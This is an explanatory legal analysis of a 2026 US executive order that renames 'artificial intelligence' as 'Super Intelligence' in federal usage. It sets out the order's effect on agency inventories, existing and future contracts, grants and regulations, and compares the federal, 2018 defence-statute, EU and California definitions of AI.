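An agency that wants to follow Order 14434 can title its next inventory "Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory", because the 2022 act requires an inventory but does not prescribe its title. It can also use the new term in the introduction and in descriptions of its own systems. The table goes through the main parts of the document.

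| Part of the inventory | Can the agency use "Super Intelligence"? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Title, introduction and web page | Yes | The act does not fix their wording |
| The agency's descriptions of its systems | Yes | The agency writes them itself |
| Column headings | Yes, subject to OMB's format | The act lets OMB decide how agencies publish the inventory |
| Title of the act and quotations from it | No | Congress wrote these words |
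| Name of a supplier's product | No | The supplier chose it, and readers need it to identify the system |
| Choice of systems to list | A new term makes no difference | The act determines what belongs in the inventory |

Some of the government's own project names are awkward to change because their acronyms include "AI". Giella mentions two Department of Energy projects, AXIS, which is short for AI-extended Interfacial Separations, and MAESTRO, in which the "A" comes from "AI". The department could rename them, but readers would then find it harder to match this year's inventory with last year's, which the order does not require it to change.

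The 2022 act in the last row of the table takes its five-part definition of artificial intelligence from a 2018 defence statute, not from section 9401(3). An official who saw "Super Intelligence" on the inventory's cover and looked up the term in Order 14434 would find section 9401(3) and apply the wrong test. The agency might then leave out a system that the act requires it to list, and the order would not excuse the omission. A sentence in the introduction explaining that the inventory covers "artificial intelligence" as the 2022 act defines it, regardless of the title, would prevent this mistake.

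Officials must carry out Order 14434 only to the "maximum extent permitted by law", so the act prevails where the two conflict. A federal appeals court in Washington interpreted similar wording in *Building and Construction Trades Department v. Allbaugh* (2002), a case about President George W. Bush's order on labour agreements for federally funded construction. The court reasoned that an agency must carry out the order if it lawfully can, but that if a statute prevents this, "the Executive Order itself instructs the agency to follow the law". An official who lists every system the act covers, and quotes the act accurately, is therefore obeying both Order 14434 and Congress.

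The word "maximum" also means that an official cannot keep "AI" in the inventory's title merely because the inventory exists under a statute. The act does not specify the title, so the order applies to it.

Such a phrase cannot make every order lawful. In 2018 another appeals court held that similar wording did not save Trump's first-term order withholding federal grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The order's central command was unlawful, and the court would not read a general promise to follow the law as cancelling it. Order 14434's central command is lawful in nearly every document it covers, so the phrase is needed only for the exceptions.

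### Lawsuits

No lawsuit challenging Order 14434, and no court ruling on it, had come to light by early December 2026. This is unsurprising, because anyone challenging all or part of the order in federal court must show that it caused them a concrete injury that the court can remedy, and annoyance at the heading of a government report does not count as one.

A federal employee disciplined for writing "AI" would at least have an injury to sue over, but probably a weak constitutional claim. The Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The employee might do better to argue that a statute required the old term in that document, because then the order would not have applied.

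Someone outside the government could have a stronger case. In February 2025 the White House began excluding Associated Press journalists from some presidential events because the news agency would not adopt "Gulf of America" as its standard name for the Gulf of Mexico. A federal judge ruled in April that this punished the agency for its viewpoint and probably violated the First Amendment. In June an appeals court allowed much of the exclusion to resume while the case continued.

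Both decisions concerned how the government could treat people who declined to use Trump's new name for the gulf, not whether he could rename it for federal purposes. A similar dispute could arise over "Super Intelligence", particularly since Trump has called people who say "artificial intelligence" the enemy. If an agency excluded a newspaper or refused an applicant a permit for using the old term, the newspaper or applicant would have a concrete injury to bring to court.

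## Whether contracts, grants and regulations are affected

Executive Order 14434 does not change the contracts, grants and regulations that existed on 29 September 2026. It can affect later ones only if officials use the term "Super Intelligence" in them, and the effect then depends on how they define it. The definition matters to companies that sell software to federal agencies, because what they must deliver, disclose or avoid can depend on whether their product counts as AI.

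### Contracts already signed

A contract keeps the meaning the parties gave it when they signed. The Supreme Court held in *Lynch v. United States* (1934) that this also protects people who contract with the government. The government had sold life insurance to servicemen during the First World War, and in 1933 Congress repealed the laws behind some of the policies. Beneficiaries sued and won. Justice Louis Brandeis reasoned that the government's rights and duties under a contract are generally those of a private party, and that Congress could not cancel the policies merely to cut spending. A president who renames a technology has a much weaker claim to alter a contract than Congress had in 1933.

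If a supplier agreed in 2025 to get an agency's permission before processing its records with AI, that requirement still covers the same software. If the contract defines AI, the definition determines which software is covered. If it doesn't, a judge asks how a reasonable person in the supplier's position would have understood "AI" in 2025, and a name that Trump chose in 2026 is weak evidence of that.

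The agency can change the contract's wording only through a written amendment, called a modification. A contracting officer, who has authority to commit the agency, must sign it, and usually the supplier signs too. Many contracts have a changes clause, which lets the contracting officer order certain changes without the supplier's agreement, such as a new description of the services, if they stay within the general scope of the contract. If the change makes the work more expensive or slower, the supplier can claim an "equitable adjustment" of the price or schedule, normally within 30 days of receiving the written order. The standard clause for commercial products, including most ready-made software, however, allows changes to the terms only by written agreement with the supplier.

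The right to refuse a contract modification does not always give a supplier much protection. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing schemes for the whole government, sends the same modification to thousands of suppliers at once, and a supplier that refuses to sign may lose its place in the scheme.

Federal procurement rules also let a contracting officer make "administrative" changes without the supplier's signature, such as naming a new paying office, as long as they do not affect either side's substantive rights. An agency could perhaps use this power to replace "AI" with "SI" throughout a contract if the new term covered exactly the same software. For a broader term, the agency would need the supplier's agreement or a power under the changes clause, and it might have to pay.

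Confusion is more likely in agencies' letters about old contracts. The order applies to official correspondence, so a programme manager may write to ask for an "SI report" when the contract requires an "AI report". The letter does not modify the contract, so the supplier still owes the same report. If the manager seems to want extra work, the supplier should ask the contracting officer in writing before doing it. Suppliers often struggle to recover the cost of work requested by an official who had no authority to order it.

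The order's exemption for existing contracts mostly repeats what contract law would require anyway. It is still useful inside the government because, without it, a cautious official might have read the instruction to use the new term "to the maximum extent permitted by law" as a duty to seek contract modifications. Contracting officers across the government might then have been negotiating changes just to replace a term.

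In Order 14434, the White House chose not to ask agencies to change existing contracts, though it had done so in other orders. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order of July 2025, requires agencies to revise existing contracts for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, "to the extent practicable and consistent with contract terms". An order of 26 February 2025 directed agencies to review their contracts and grants and "terminate or modify" them where possible to reduce or reallocate spending, according to ENR's *Trump Orders Agency Heads to Review and 'Terminate or Modify' Contracts*.

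Contract clauses can outlast the executive order that led to them. When Trump rescinded 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda in January 2025, contractors wanted to know what would happen to the clauses based on them. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums* said the full effect would be unknown until agencies acted, for example by withdrawing the related rules. If revoking an order does not by itself delete the clauses based on it, an order that only renames something will not change clauses it does not mention.

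### Grants

A university that accepted a 2025 award for "artificial intelligence research" can go on spending it on the same research.

Agencies often have more power over grants than over purchases. Many awards let the agency amend the conditions and treat the recipient's next withdrawal as acceptance. A recipient that finds "SI" in an amendment should read the amendment before drawing more money. Government-wide grant rules also let an agency end an award that no longer serves its priorities, if the award's terms allow it. The agency would have to rely on those terms, because Order 14434 gives it no reason to penalize a project for using the old name.

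Agencies can use the new term in new grant announcements, as the Department of Energy already has. If the money comes from a statute that funds AI research, that statute still limits what the agency may pay for. The main risk is that the new term deters suitable applicants. For example, a laboratory with a modest model for predicting crop disease might see "Super Intelligence" in an announcement's title and assume the agency wants only frontier systems.

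### Regulations

A regulation that defines AI keeps its definition until the agency amends it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) normally requires public notice and comment for an amendment. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency must use the same procedure to amend a rule as it used to issue it.

A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025, for example, restricts American investment in Chinese companies that develop certain AI systems. Its definition of "AI system" opens with almost the same words as section 9401(3). Treasury officials may now write "SI" in a press release about the rule, but an investor still has to apply the definition in the rule. Treasury took public comments before issuing the rule. It might claim an exemption from doing so for an amendment, because the APA's public comment procedure does not apply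 to foreign affairs, but it would still have to publish the new text.

The APA also lets an agency skip public comment when comment is "unnecessary", which courts take to mean that the change is minor or technical. An agency could plausibly use this exception to replace the old name with the new one, but not to change the definition as well, because that might bring new companies under the rule or release others from it.

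An agency can also, less visibly, reinterpret a regulation without changing its text or inviting comment. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a judge may defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation if the text is genuinely ambiguous, so agencies have more room to reinterpret regulations than statutes. But the judge should not defer to a new reading that unfairly surprises people who relied on the old one. A company that had built its compliance programme around a 2024 definition would have a good argument for unfair surprise.

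### Solicitations, clauses and questionnaires

Agencies have far more freedom with documents they have not yet written. Most buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a shared rulebook the administration has been rewriting since 2025. Detailed instructions about AI come mainly from two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 to replace a Biden-era pair. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers how they buy it. OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) summarizes the buying rules as a preference for American AI, duties to manage risk, and protections for interoperability, so that products work with other suppliers' systems.

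Memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 both use the five-part definition of AI in the 2018 defence statute, not the one in section 9401(3). The agencies' AI inventories use the same definition. M-25-21 adds that no system is too simple to count as AI, but it excludes software that only follows human-written rules. M-25-22 excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor or a map program.

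If a contracting officer drafts a clause to carry out M-25-22 but defines "SI" by citing Order 14434, the clause will apply the definition in section 9401(3). A supplier may then have to document a map program that OMB meant to leave out.

The new term will probably spread through templates, because contracting staff reuse standard wording. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a memo of 20 October from John Tenaglia, who directs contracting policy at the Pentagon. It supplies three texts that staff can adapt when they buy LLMs:

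- a memorandum for the office that needs the product, which selects the transparency requirements;
- solicitation language that tells vendors which documents to provide;
- contract language for the description of the work.

If a template used "SI" in the solicitation and "AI" in the contract, every purchase based on it would contain the mismatch. Tenaglia advises staff to define key terms in contracting language, which would prevent most of the problems these mismatches cause.

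The Pentagon's templates implement Trump's 2025 order on LLMs and a later OMB memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies to match, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Vendors must supply model and system cards, which describe how a system was trained and how it scored on tests of accuracy and bias. These requirements apply only to LLMs, a much narrower category than AI or SI. If a drafter replaced "LLM" with "SI" to match the new terminology, the requirements would also cover software such as a program that forecasts electricity demand.

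A solicitation might also use "SI" without defining it. The order's definition would not automatically extend to the resulting contract, because section 3(a), as quoted on NIST's computer security website, applies it "for purposes of this order, and except where otherwise provided by law". A judge would probably still adopt the order's meaning, since a federal agency had used an official federal term and the supplier could have looked it up. But the supplier could reply that researchers have long used "superintelligence" for something much narrower.

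The rules on ambiguous contracts make it risky for a supplier to keep quiet and rely on that reply. When the government drafts unclear wording, the supplier usually wins the dispute if its reading was reasonable and it relied on that reading when it bid. But a supplier loses this advantage if the ambiguity was obvious and it didn't ask about it before bidding. After two months of news coverage about what "Super Intelligence" means, it would be hard for a supplier to argue that the ambiguity of an undefined "SI" wasn't obvious.

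Companies that do not sell AI may also be asked about SI. In M-25-22, OMB tells agencies to consider whether a solicitation should require vendors to disclose any AI they use to do the work. A translation company that drafts with a language model could therefore be asked about SI, and so could an accountant whose software flags unusual payments.

### What agencies have done since September

NIST has begun the update it announced in its notice. It also notes on its computer security site that many earlier NIST publications use "artificial intelligence", which helps readers connect the new pages with the old documents. This is useful for contracts that require a supplier to follow NIST's 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework*. Such a contract still refers to that document, even if NIST renames a later edition.

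NIST's use of the new term is mixed so far. *Super intelligence*, the agency's main page on the subject, applies the term to everything from scientific machine learning to AI agents. NIST's centre for testing AI models is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the same page lists two partner centres with "AI" in their names. The page also links to an item on preparing for incidents in "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". A hospital or bank that uses ordinary AI might easily conclude from that title that the item covers only the most powerful systems. NIST also writes the term in lower case in running text, which makes it look more like the word researchers use.

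GSA announced new AI purchasing rules just after the order. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported on 2 October that the rules would take effect on 19 October and included changes that industry groups had requested during a public comment period. If GSA later replaced "AI" with "SI" in the rules and kept the definition, suppliers would have little to object to. But if it widened the definition, they could fairly say they had never commented on the broader rule. Federal procurement law generally requires agencies to seek comment on purchasing policies that significantly affect contractors.

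The State Department cable that DiMolfetta and Heckman reported makes an exception for legal language. Contract clauses are legal language in the ordinary sense, so the department's contracting staff have a good reason to leave old clauses unchanged.

Giella found that officials were mostly complying with the order, although the wording on several agencies' websites was mixed. The Super Intelligence Task Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has gone further than most by issuing compliance guidance under the new name. The guidance gives companies no new statutory duty, but a company under investigation would want to show that it had considered it. That will be easier if the company's files link the "AI" in its risk assessments to the "SI" in the guidance.

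Most of this activity concerns websites, correspondence and guidance. None of these reports describes an agency amending a regulation or reopening a signed contract just to insert the new term.

### A 2025 contract with a 2027 modification

This example is invented, but its parts are ordinary. On 10 March 2025 a federal benefits agency hires a company to process claims. The contract defines AI by citing section 9401(3) and forbids the company to use it on claimants' records without the agency's written consent. In June 2025 the company hires a scanning firm under a subcontract that also restricts "AI". The scanning firm reads handwriting with a program that predicts which letters a person wrote. The program is modest, but it counts as AI under section 9401(3).

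When Trump signs Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, nothing changes for any of the three parties. The company still needs permission for the handwriting program.

On 1 March 2027 the agency and the company sign a modification that adds appeals to the work. It also requires the company to list, by 31 March, every "SI" system that it or its subcontractors use. The subcontract still uses the term "AI". The definitions of the two terms determine whether they cover the same systems.

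If the modification defines SI by citing section 9401(3) and the subcontract defines AI the same way, the two terms have the same meaning. The scanning firm then reports its handwriting program, and the company puts it on the list.

If the scanning firm's lawyers had chatbots in mind and defined AI as software that generates text, images or sound from a user's instructions, the handwriting program counts as SI under the modification but not as AI under the subcontract. The company must give the agency a complete list, but the scanning firm has no contractual duty to help complete it. The agency has no contract with the scanning firm, so it will pursue the company. The mismatch dates from June 2025, when the company passed on a narrower restriction than the one it had accepted, but the new reporting duty makes it expensive.

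The parties might also leave SI undefined in the modification. The scanning firm could then answer in good faith that a program that reads handwriting is not super intelligent.

Finally, Congress could enact a new definition of SI in July 2027 that covers only frontier systems. If the modification defined SI "as federal law defines it", the parties could disagree over whether that meant the law on 1 March or the law when the company files a later report. Either way, the 2025 ban would still cover the handwriting program.

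| SI in the modification | AI in the subcontract | Position of the handwriting program |
|---|---|---|
| As in section 9401(3) | As in section 9401(3) | Counts under both |
| As in section 9401(3) | Software that generates text, images or sound | Counts only under the modification |
| No definition | As in section 9401(3) | Counts under the subcontract; probably counts under the modification |
| "As federal law defines it", after Congress adopts a narrower meaning | As in section 9401(3) in June 2025 | Counts under the subcontract; disputed under the modification |

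One sentence in the modification would close these gaps:

"In this contract, 'Super Intelligence', 'SI', 'artificial intelligence' and 'AI' all mean artificial intelligence as 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3) defined it on 1 March 2027."

The date keeps a later statute from unintentionally changing the agreement. Parties who want the definition to change when Congress amends it can replace the date with "as amended". If the clause exists to carry out M-25-22, they should cite the 2018 definition instead. Most importantly, all the documents should cite the same definition.

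The company must also add the sentence to the subcontract, because a modification between the company and the agency does not bind the scanning firm. The firm may ask for more money if the sentence increases what it has to report, but paying more is still likely to cost less than a dispute in 2028 over what the parties meant.

### Advice for companies

Order 14434 does not bind private parties or states. A company can still sell products as "AI", and two companies can write "AI" in a contract with each other even if both work for the government. A state agency can also use the term in its own purchasing.

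States that take federal grants will still have to read the new term. A California agency could receive an award with a condition about "SI" while Governor Newsom's order requires it to write "AI". It can comply with both by keeping "AI" in its own documents and noting there that the federal award uses "SI".

The law firm Dickey sees no need to rewrite existing contracts or worry about every reference to AI. Another firm, Wiley, expects the new term to appear in procurement papers, so companies should first check the documents they use to bid for federal work.

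A company policy that treats "AI" as including the order's "Super Intelligence" covers the simplest cases. Staff who answer federal questionnaires also need to know about the policy, but they should check the document for a definition before relying on it. If the document doesn't define the term, they should ask the contracting officer which definition applies and keep a record of the answer.

Such records are worth keeping because of the False Claims Act, under which a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case about the prices pharmacies reported to Medicare and Medicaid, the Supreme Court held that a company's liability depends on what it actually believed, not on what somebody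 else might reasonably have believed. A manager who honestly misread "SI" would have a defence, but one who suspected that the term covered the company's software and answered no without checking would be at much greater risk of liability.

Companies have less reason to update existing contracts quickly. Replacing "AI" with "SI" in a private agreement brings no legal benefit, and a careless replacement could change what the agreement covers. They can add a definition at renewal, when both sides are reviewing the terms.

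## What the present federal definition of AI covers

Order 14434 borrows its meaning of Super Intelligence from section 9401(3), which covers far more than chatbots and leaves some ordinary software in doubt.

### The text, element by element

The first of the definition's two sentences, as Counsel Stack's *Definitions* prints it, describes artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system" that "can" pursue "human-defined" objectives by producing any of three outputs: predictions, recommendations or decisions. The phrase "influencing real or virtual environments" follows the list of outputs. The second sentence describes AI systems as using their inputs to perceive environments, turn what they perceive into models, and use the models to work out options.

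A "machine-based system" can be software, hardware or both, but not a committee that follows a printed flow chart. The word "system" is less clear when applied to a file of model weights, the numbers that a language model acquires in training. The file cannot predict anything until a program runs it, and section 9401(3) does not settle whether the file alone is artificial intelligence. The word "can" makes ability the test, so a fraud detector that an agency has bought but never switched on still counts.

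The objectives must be "human-defined". The human may be a developer who trains a program to spot tumours or a user who asks an agent to book a flight, and neither has to specify every step. The phrase is harder to apply to a system that starts pursuing something nobody asked for. A strict reading would exclude that system from the definition just as it became dangerous. The word "can" probably prevents this, because a system that is able to work towards human objectives still meets the definition while it is doing something else.

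Any one of the three outputs is enough. In statistics, a prediction doesn't have to be about the future, so a program that estimates whether an email already in the inbox is spam makes a prediction. The list, which Congress enacted nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared, doesn't include generated text or images. A language model still qualifies because it writes by predicting one piece of text after another. The definition covers image generators slightly less clearly, though most work by repeatedly predicting how to remove noise from an image.

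The requirement of "influencing real or virtual environments" excludes very little, since even an inbox or a bank's ledger is a virtual environment. The grammar leaves it unclear whether "influencing" applies to predictions and recommendations or only to decisions. This could matter for a prediction that nobody acts on, but such cases are rare because people usually buy predictions to use them.

The second sentence of the definition matters more. Its middle step is to "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner". A model here is a simplified representation of some part of the world, such as a table showing how often each word turns up in spam. The third step uses inference, which means applying the model to a new case. "In an automated manner" means that a computer has to build the model from data, so rules that a programmer writes by hand don't meet this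 part of the definition.

Lawyers could disagree about whether the three steps are requirements. The first sentence opens with "means" and is complete on its own, so the second may only describe how AI systems usually work. The summaries by Wiley and Giella encourage that view by giving only the first sentence. But courts try to give every part of a statute some effect, and the second sentence would have almost none if a system could skip all three steps. The argument that they are requirements seems stronger, mainly because the first sentence alone might cover most software, including a lift controller that "decides" which floor to visit first.

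However, the second sentence describes systems that perceive "real and virtual environments", so it cannot apply word for word to a spam filter, which perceives only email.

### Where the definition came from

The text's history helps with that last difficulty. Congress took the wording from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which adopted its first principles on AI in May 2019 with American support. The first sentence of section 9401(3) repeats the OECD's definition almost exactly. The three steps come from an explanation by the OECD's expert group.

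Congress made two changes to the explanation. Where the experts had written "and/or", as in "real and/or virtual environments", the statute has "and". This change looks stylistic. Congress is unlikely to have meant to exclude software such as spam filters, which don't perceive the physical world, and a judge would probably read "and" loosely. The second change is substantive. The experts included models that people build manually, which covered older "expert systems", programs whose rules specialists write one by one. Congress kept only models built by automated means.

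The definition became law as section 5002 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which set up a national programme of AI research, education and standards. A wide definition suited a research programme because it allowed funding for many kinds of project. The section begins with "In this chapter", so the definition applies only to that chapter of the US Code unless another law or order expressly adopts it.

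Presidents of both parties have used the definition in section 9401(3). Joe Biden adopted it in section 3 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on safe and trustworthy AI. He also wanted developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but the definition was too broad to identify those models because it covers even spam filters. Biden therefore added a second term, "dual-use foundation model", for models with at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) and a potential for serious harm. He also set a provisional reporting threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training.

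Three days after revoking that order, Trump signed Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Section 3 of the Federal Register text gives AI "the meaning set forth in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)". The revoked order used the same definition, although the two presidents disagreed about how far to regulate AI.

### The 2018 definition and the laws that use it

The other main federal definition is in section 238(g) of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, which became law in August 2018. Agencies already apply it to their AI inventories and to purchases under the budget office's memoranda. It provides that artificial intelligence "includes" five things:

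- a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves with data;
- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
- a system designed to think or act like a human, such as a neural network;
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task;
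- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that perceives, plans and acts to achieve goals.

Some items on the list depend on what a system does, and others on what its designers intended. The list's contrast between acting like a human and acting rationally resembles one in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. The same section gave the defense secretary a year to settle on a definition for the Pentagon, so Congress may have meant the list as a stopgap, but other laws then copied it.

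The 2018 definition is looser than section 9401(3) because it says what artificial intelligence "includes" rather than what it "means". Courts usually treat a definition with "means" as complete and a list after "includes" as a set of examples. The Supreme Court discussed the difference in *Burgess v. United States* (2008), a drug-sentencing case. A system that matches none of the five items might therefore still be artificial intelligence under the 2018 statute.

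Congress has never chosen between the two definitions. The AI in Government Act, which uses the 2018 definition, became law on 27 December 2020. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which uses the new one, became law five days later.

| Law, order or memorandum | Definition of AI |
|---|---|
| National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 | Section 9401(3) |
| Research provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | Section 9401(3) |
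| Orders 14110 (2023, since revoked) and 14179 (2025) | Section 9401(3) |
| AI in Government Act of 2020 | Section 238(g) |
| AI Training Act of 2022, for federal purchasing staff | Section 238(g) |
| Advancing American AI Act of 2022, on inventories | Section 238(g) |
| Budget office memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18 (2024) | Section 238(g) |
| Their replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22 (2025) | Section 238(g) |

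The split has lasted through two sets of OMB memoranda. President Biden's AI order used the definition in section 9401(3), but OMB's two 2024 memoranda took theirs from the statutes on agencies' own use of AI. Trump's Order 14179 required OMB to revise both memoranda within 60 days, but the replacements kept that 2018 definition.

Some federal documents that mention AI do not define it. Executive Order 14318 of July 2025 speeds up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI training, inference and similar work. Its definitions cover turbines and transformers but not AI, so readers have to rely on the term's ordinary meaning.

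Order 14434 gives SI a single meaning, so programmes that use the 2018 definition of AI have no matching definition of SI. This is usually harmless because a trained model satisfies both definitions, but some cases may meet only one. A new method for training neural networks that exists only in a mathematician's paper is a "set of techniques" under the 2018 statute, but it is not yet a machine-based system. A hospital's cleaning robot that turns whenever it bumps into a wall arguably meets the first item on the 2018 list, because it works in unpredictable surroundings without supervision. It builds no model, so section 9401(3) excludes it if the three steps are requirements. M-25-21 also excludes it, as software that only follows human-written rules, but the 2018 statute has no such exclusion.

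An official in one of these programmes could argue that SI takes the 2018 meaning there, because the order's definition applies "except where otherwise provided by law" and a statute already defines AI for the programme. The weak point in this argument is that the statute defines "artificial intelligence" but not "Super Intelligence".

### A payroll calculator, a spam filter and a frontier agent

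Suppose an agency's payroll calculator multiplies hours by an hourly rate, applies time and a half for overtime, and subtracts tax according to a published table. It is machine-based, people set its objective, and it affects bank accounts. It is doubtful whether it produces one of the listed outputs. Most people would call the result a calculation, although a lawyer could argue that the amount of tax withheld is a decision. If the definition's three steps are requirements, the calculator is not AI under section 9401(3), and therefore not SI, because it never builds a model from data.

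Whether a payroll package counts as SI can change when the supplier updates it. If the new version uses a model trained on old timesheets to flag suspicious claims for review, that feature makes predictions from a model and counts as SI. The definition has no rule for whether the whole package then counts too. A supplier would therefore have trouble answering a federal questionnaire that asks only whether a product "is" SI, and it would be safer to describe the feature.

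A spam filter is a much easier case, if it learns. A simple one starts with messages that users have already sorted. Suppose the word "prize" appears in 80 of the messages marked as spam and 6 of the others. On this evidence, a new message containing "prize" has a 93% chance (80 out of 86) of being spam. A real filter combines the evidence from many words and moves the message to the junk folder if the total passes some limit.

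That filter meets every part of the definition. People set its objective, and it makes a prediction and then a decision that changes the contents of an inbox. It also takes in messages, turns them into a table of word frequencies and applies the table to new mail. It is therefore AI under section 9401(3) and Super Intelligence under the order. A filter that blocks only the addresses an administrator has typed into a list has the same status under the definition as the payroll calculator.

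A frontier agent, which is a large language model that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line, plainly meets the definition of SI. When asked to fix a faulty program, it reads the files, forms a plan, edits the code and runs tests until the fault is gone. Its developers built the underlying model by automated analysis of vast amounts of text, and the agent applies that model at every step.

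A company may run hundreds of copies of the agent, which give one another instructions, and section 9401(3) has no rule for whether they count as one system or hundreds. An agent may also take its objective from another agent. If a person set the original task, the objective is still human-defined in a reasonable sense, but the connection to that person weakens as more agents pass the task along. These questions could matter to someone compiling an inventory, but they don't put the agent outside the definition.

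Section 9401(3) has no grades, so the agent is no more SI than the spam filter is.

### Super Intelligence and superintelligence

Researchers define "superintelligence" by ability alone. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including the design of better machines. The best-known definition is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

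Bostrom's test requires very high performance across a very wide range of tasks. His example of a system that fails is Deep Fritz, which beat the world chess champion in 2006 but was good only at chess. A spam filter fails for the same reason, even if it sorts messages far faster than a person could.

The frontier agent is harder to classify under Bostrom's definition. It may outdo leading specialists in some fields, and researchers can argue about how close that brings it to "virtually all domains", but the answer doesn't affect whether it is SI. Most SI falls far short of superintelligence, but almost any superintelligence would also count as SI, because a machine that outperformed people at nearly everything could surely make predictions for them.

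Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described Trump's choice as "an existing term of art", a phrase that specialists already use in a settled sense. That existing meaning makes the clash with the order's definition worse than an invented name would have. Giella quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warning about "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", and reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. A reader who applied the order's definition would think that the ban Sanders wants covers software as ordinary as spam filters.

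The two terms are spelled differently but sound alike at a congressional hearing. Trump does not always distinguish them. On 4 December he called SI "a much more accurate term" and added, "Sometimes it might be too super." The second remark makes sense if he meant the most powerful systems, but very little if he meant everything in section 9401(3).

### Definitions in the EU and the states

In November 2023, OECD members revised the definition that Congress had copied. Under the new version, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and its objectives may be "explicit or implicit" instead of human-defined. The OECD also added "content" to the list of outputs, which makes clear that the definition covers image generators. Congress has not updated section 9401(3), which still contains the 2019 version.

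The EU's AI Act of 2024 follows the newer text. It covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A recital, an introductory passage that explains the law, excludes systems based only on rules that people wrote. The payroll calculator is therefore much more clearly outside the EU definition than the US one.

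The federal and EU definitions differ on very simple forecasting. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the EU definition exclude basic predictions, such as an estimate based on a historical average. A canteen program that predicts how many customers will come next Monday by averaging the last ten Mondays is therefore not an AI system under the guidelines. It is arguably SI under section 9401(3), because it makes a prediction for a human objective using a model, though a very small one, that it calculated automatically. The guidelines do not bind the EU's courts, but companies will follow them until a court disagrees.

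California adopted a general definition in 2024 that also follows the newer OECD approach. It covers an "engineered or machine-based system" that varies in autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs of any kind. The definition in Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, is similar but does not mention autonomy. So when Governor Newsom told California agencies to keep saying "AI", the term already had a slightly different meaning in California than in federal law.

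California also has a far narrower law for the most powerful models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold Biden had used. Counting words to train the spam filter would take well under a billion. The California law's scope is much closer than that of section 9401(3) to what most people would expect "Super Intelligence" to mean.

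| System | SI, through section 9401(3) | 2018 definition | EU AI Act | California's frontier law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll calculator with fixed rules | No, if the three steps are requirements | Probably not | No | No |
| Cleaning robot with fixed rules | No, if the three steps are requirements | Arguably yes | No | No |
| Canteen forecast from an average | Arguably yes | Unclear | No, under the guidelines | No |
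| Spam filter that learns | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frontier agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its model passed the training threshold |

A maker's legal duties depend on more than where its system falls in the table. The EU treats an ordinary spam filter as AI but attaches almost no duties to it, because most duties in the AI Act depend on how risky the use is. Section 9401(3) imposes no duties by itself and has effect only through the laws, orders and contracts that use its definition. The doubt about whether the canteen program is AI therefore matters only if one of those applies to the canteen.

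## The new definition to be proposed to Congress

Order 14434 does not change the scope of federal AI law, but it orders a draft that Congress could use to do so. The draft was due on 28 November 2026.

### Who has to write it

According to lawyers' summaries by Wiley and by Dickey, the order requires the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, Michael Kratsios, to submit proposed wording for a federal definition of SI, along with possible changes to existing statutory references to AI. He must also recommend any further executive action. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, adds that the proposal must assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or supersede the one in section 9401(3).

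The recommendations go to the president. The proposed wording is ultimately meant for Congress, but it probably goes to the president first too, because Kratsios works for him and the Constitution makes the president responsible for recommending laws. That would explain why some reports name the president as the recipient and others name Congress.

The task belongs to Kratsios, though some accounts give it to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The confusion is understandable because the council and Kratsios's post have similar names, and Trump's January 2025 order setting up PCAST makes the holder of that post one of its two co-chairs (Federal Register, 2025). The council has up to 24 members, most of them from outside the government, and it advises the president and answers requests from its co-chairs. Kratsios could therefore ask the council for its opinion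 of a definition, but he would still be responsible for the draft.

### The deadline

The 60-day deadline passed on the Saturday after Thanksgiving. News searches on 6 December found no submission, published draft or announced delay, and no statement from Kratsios about the task.

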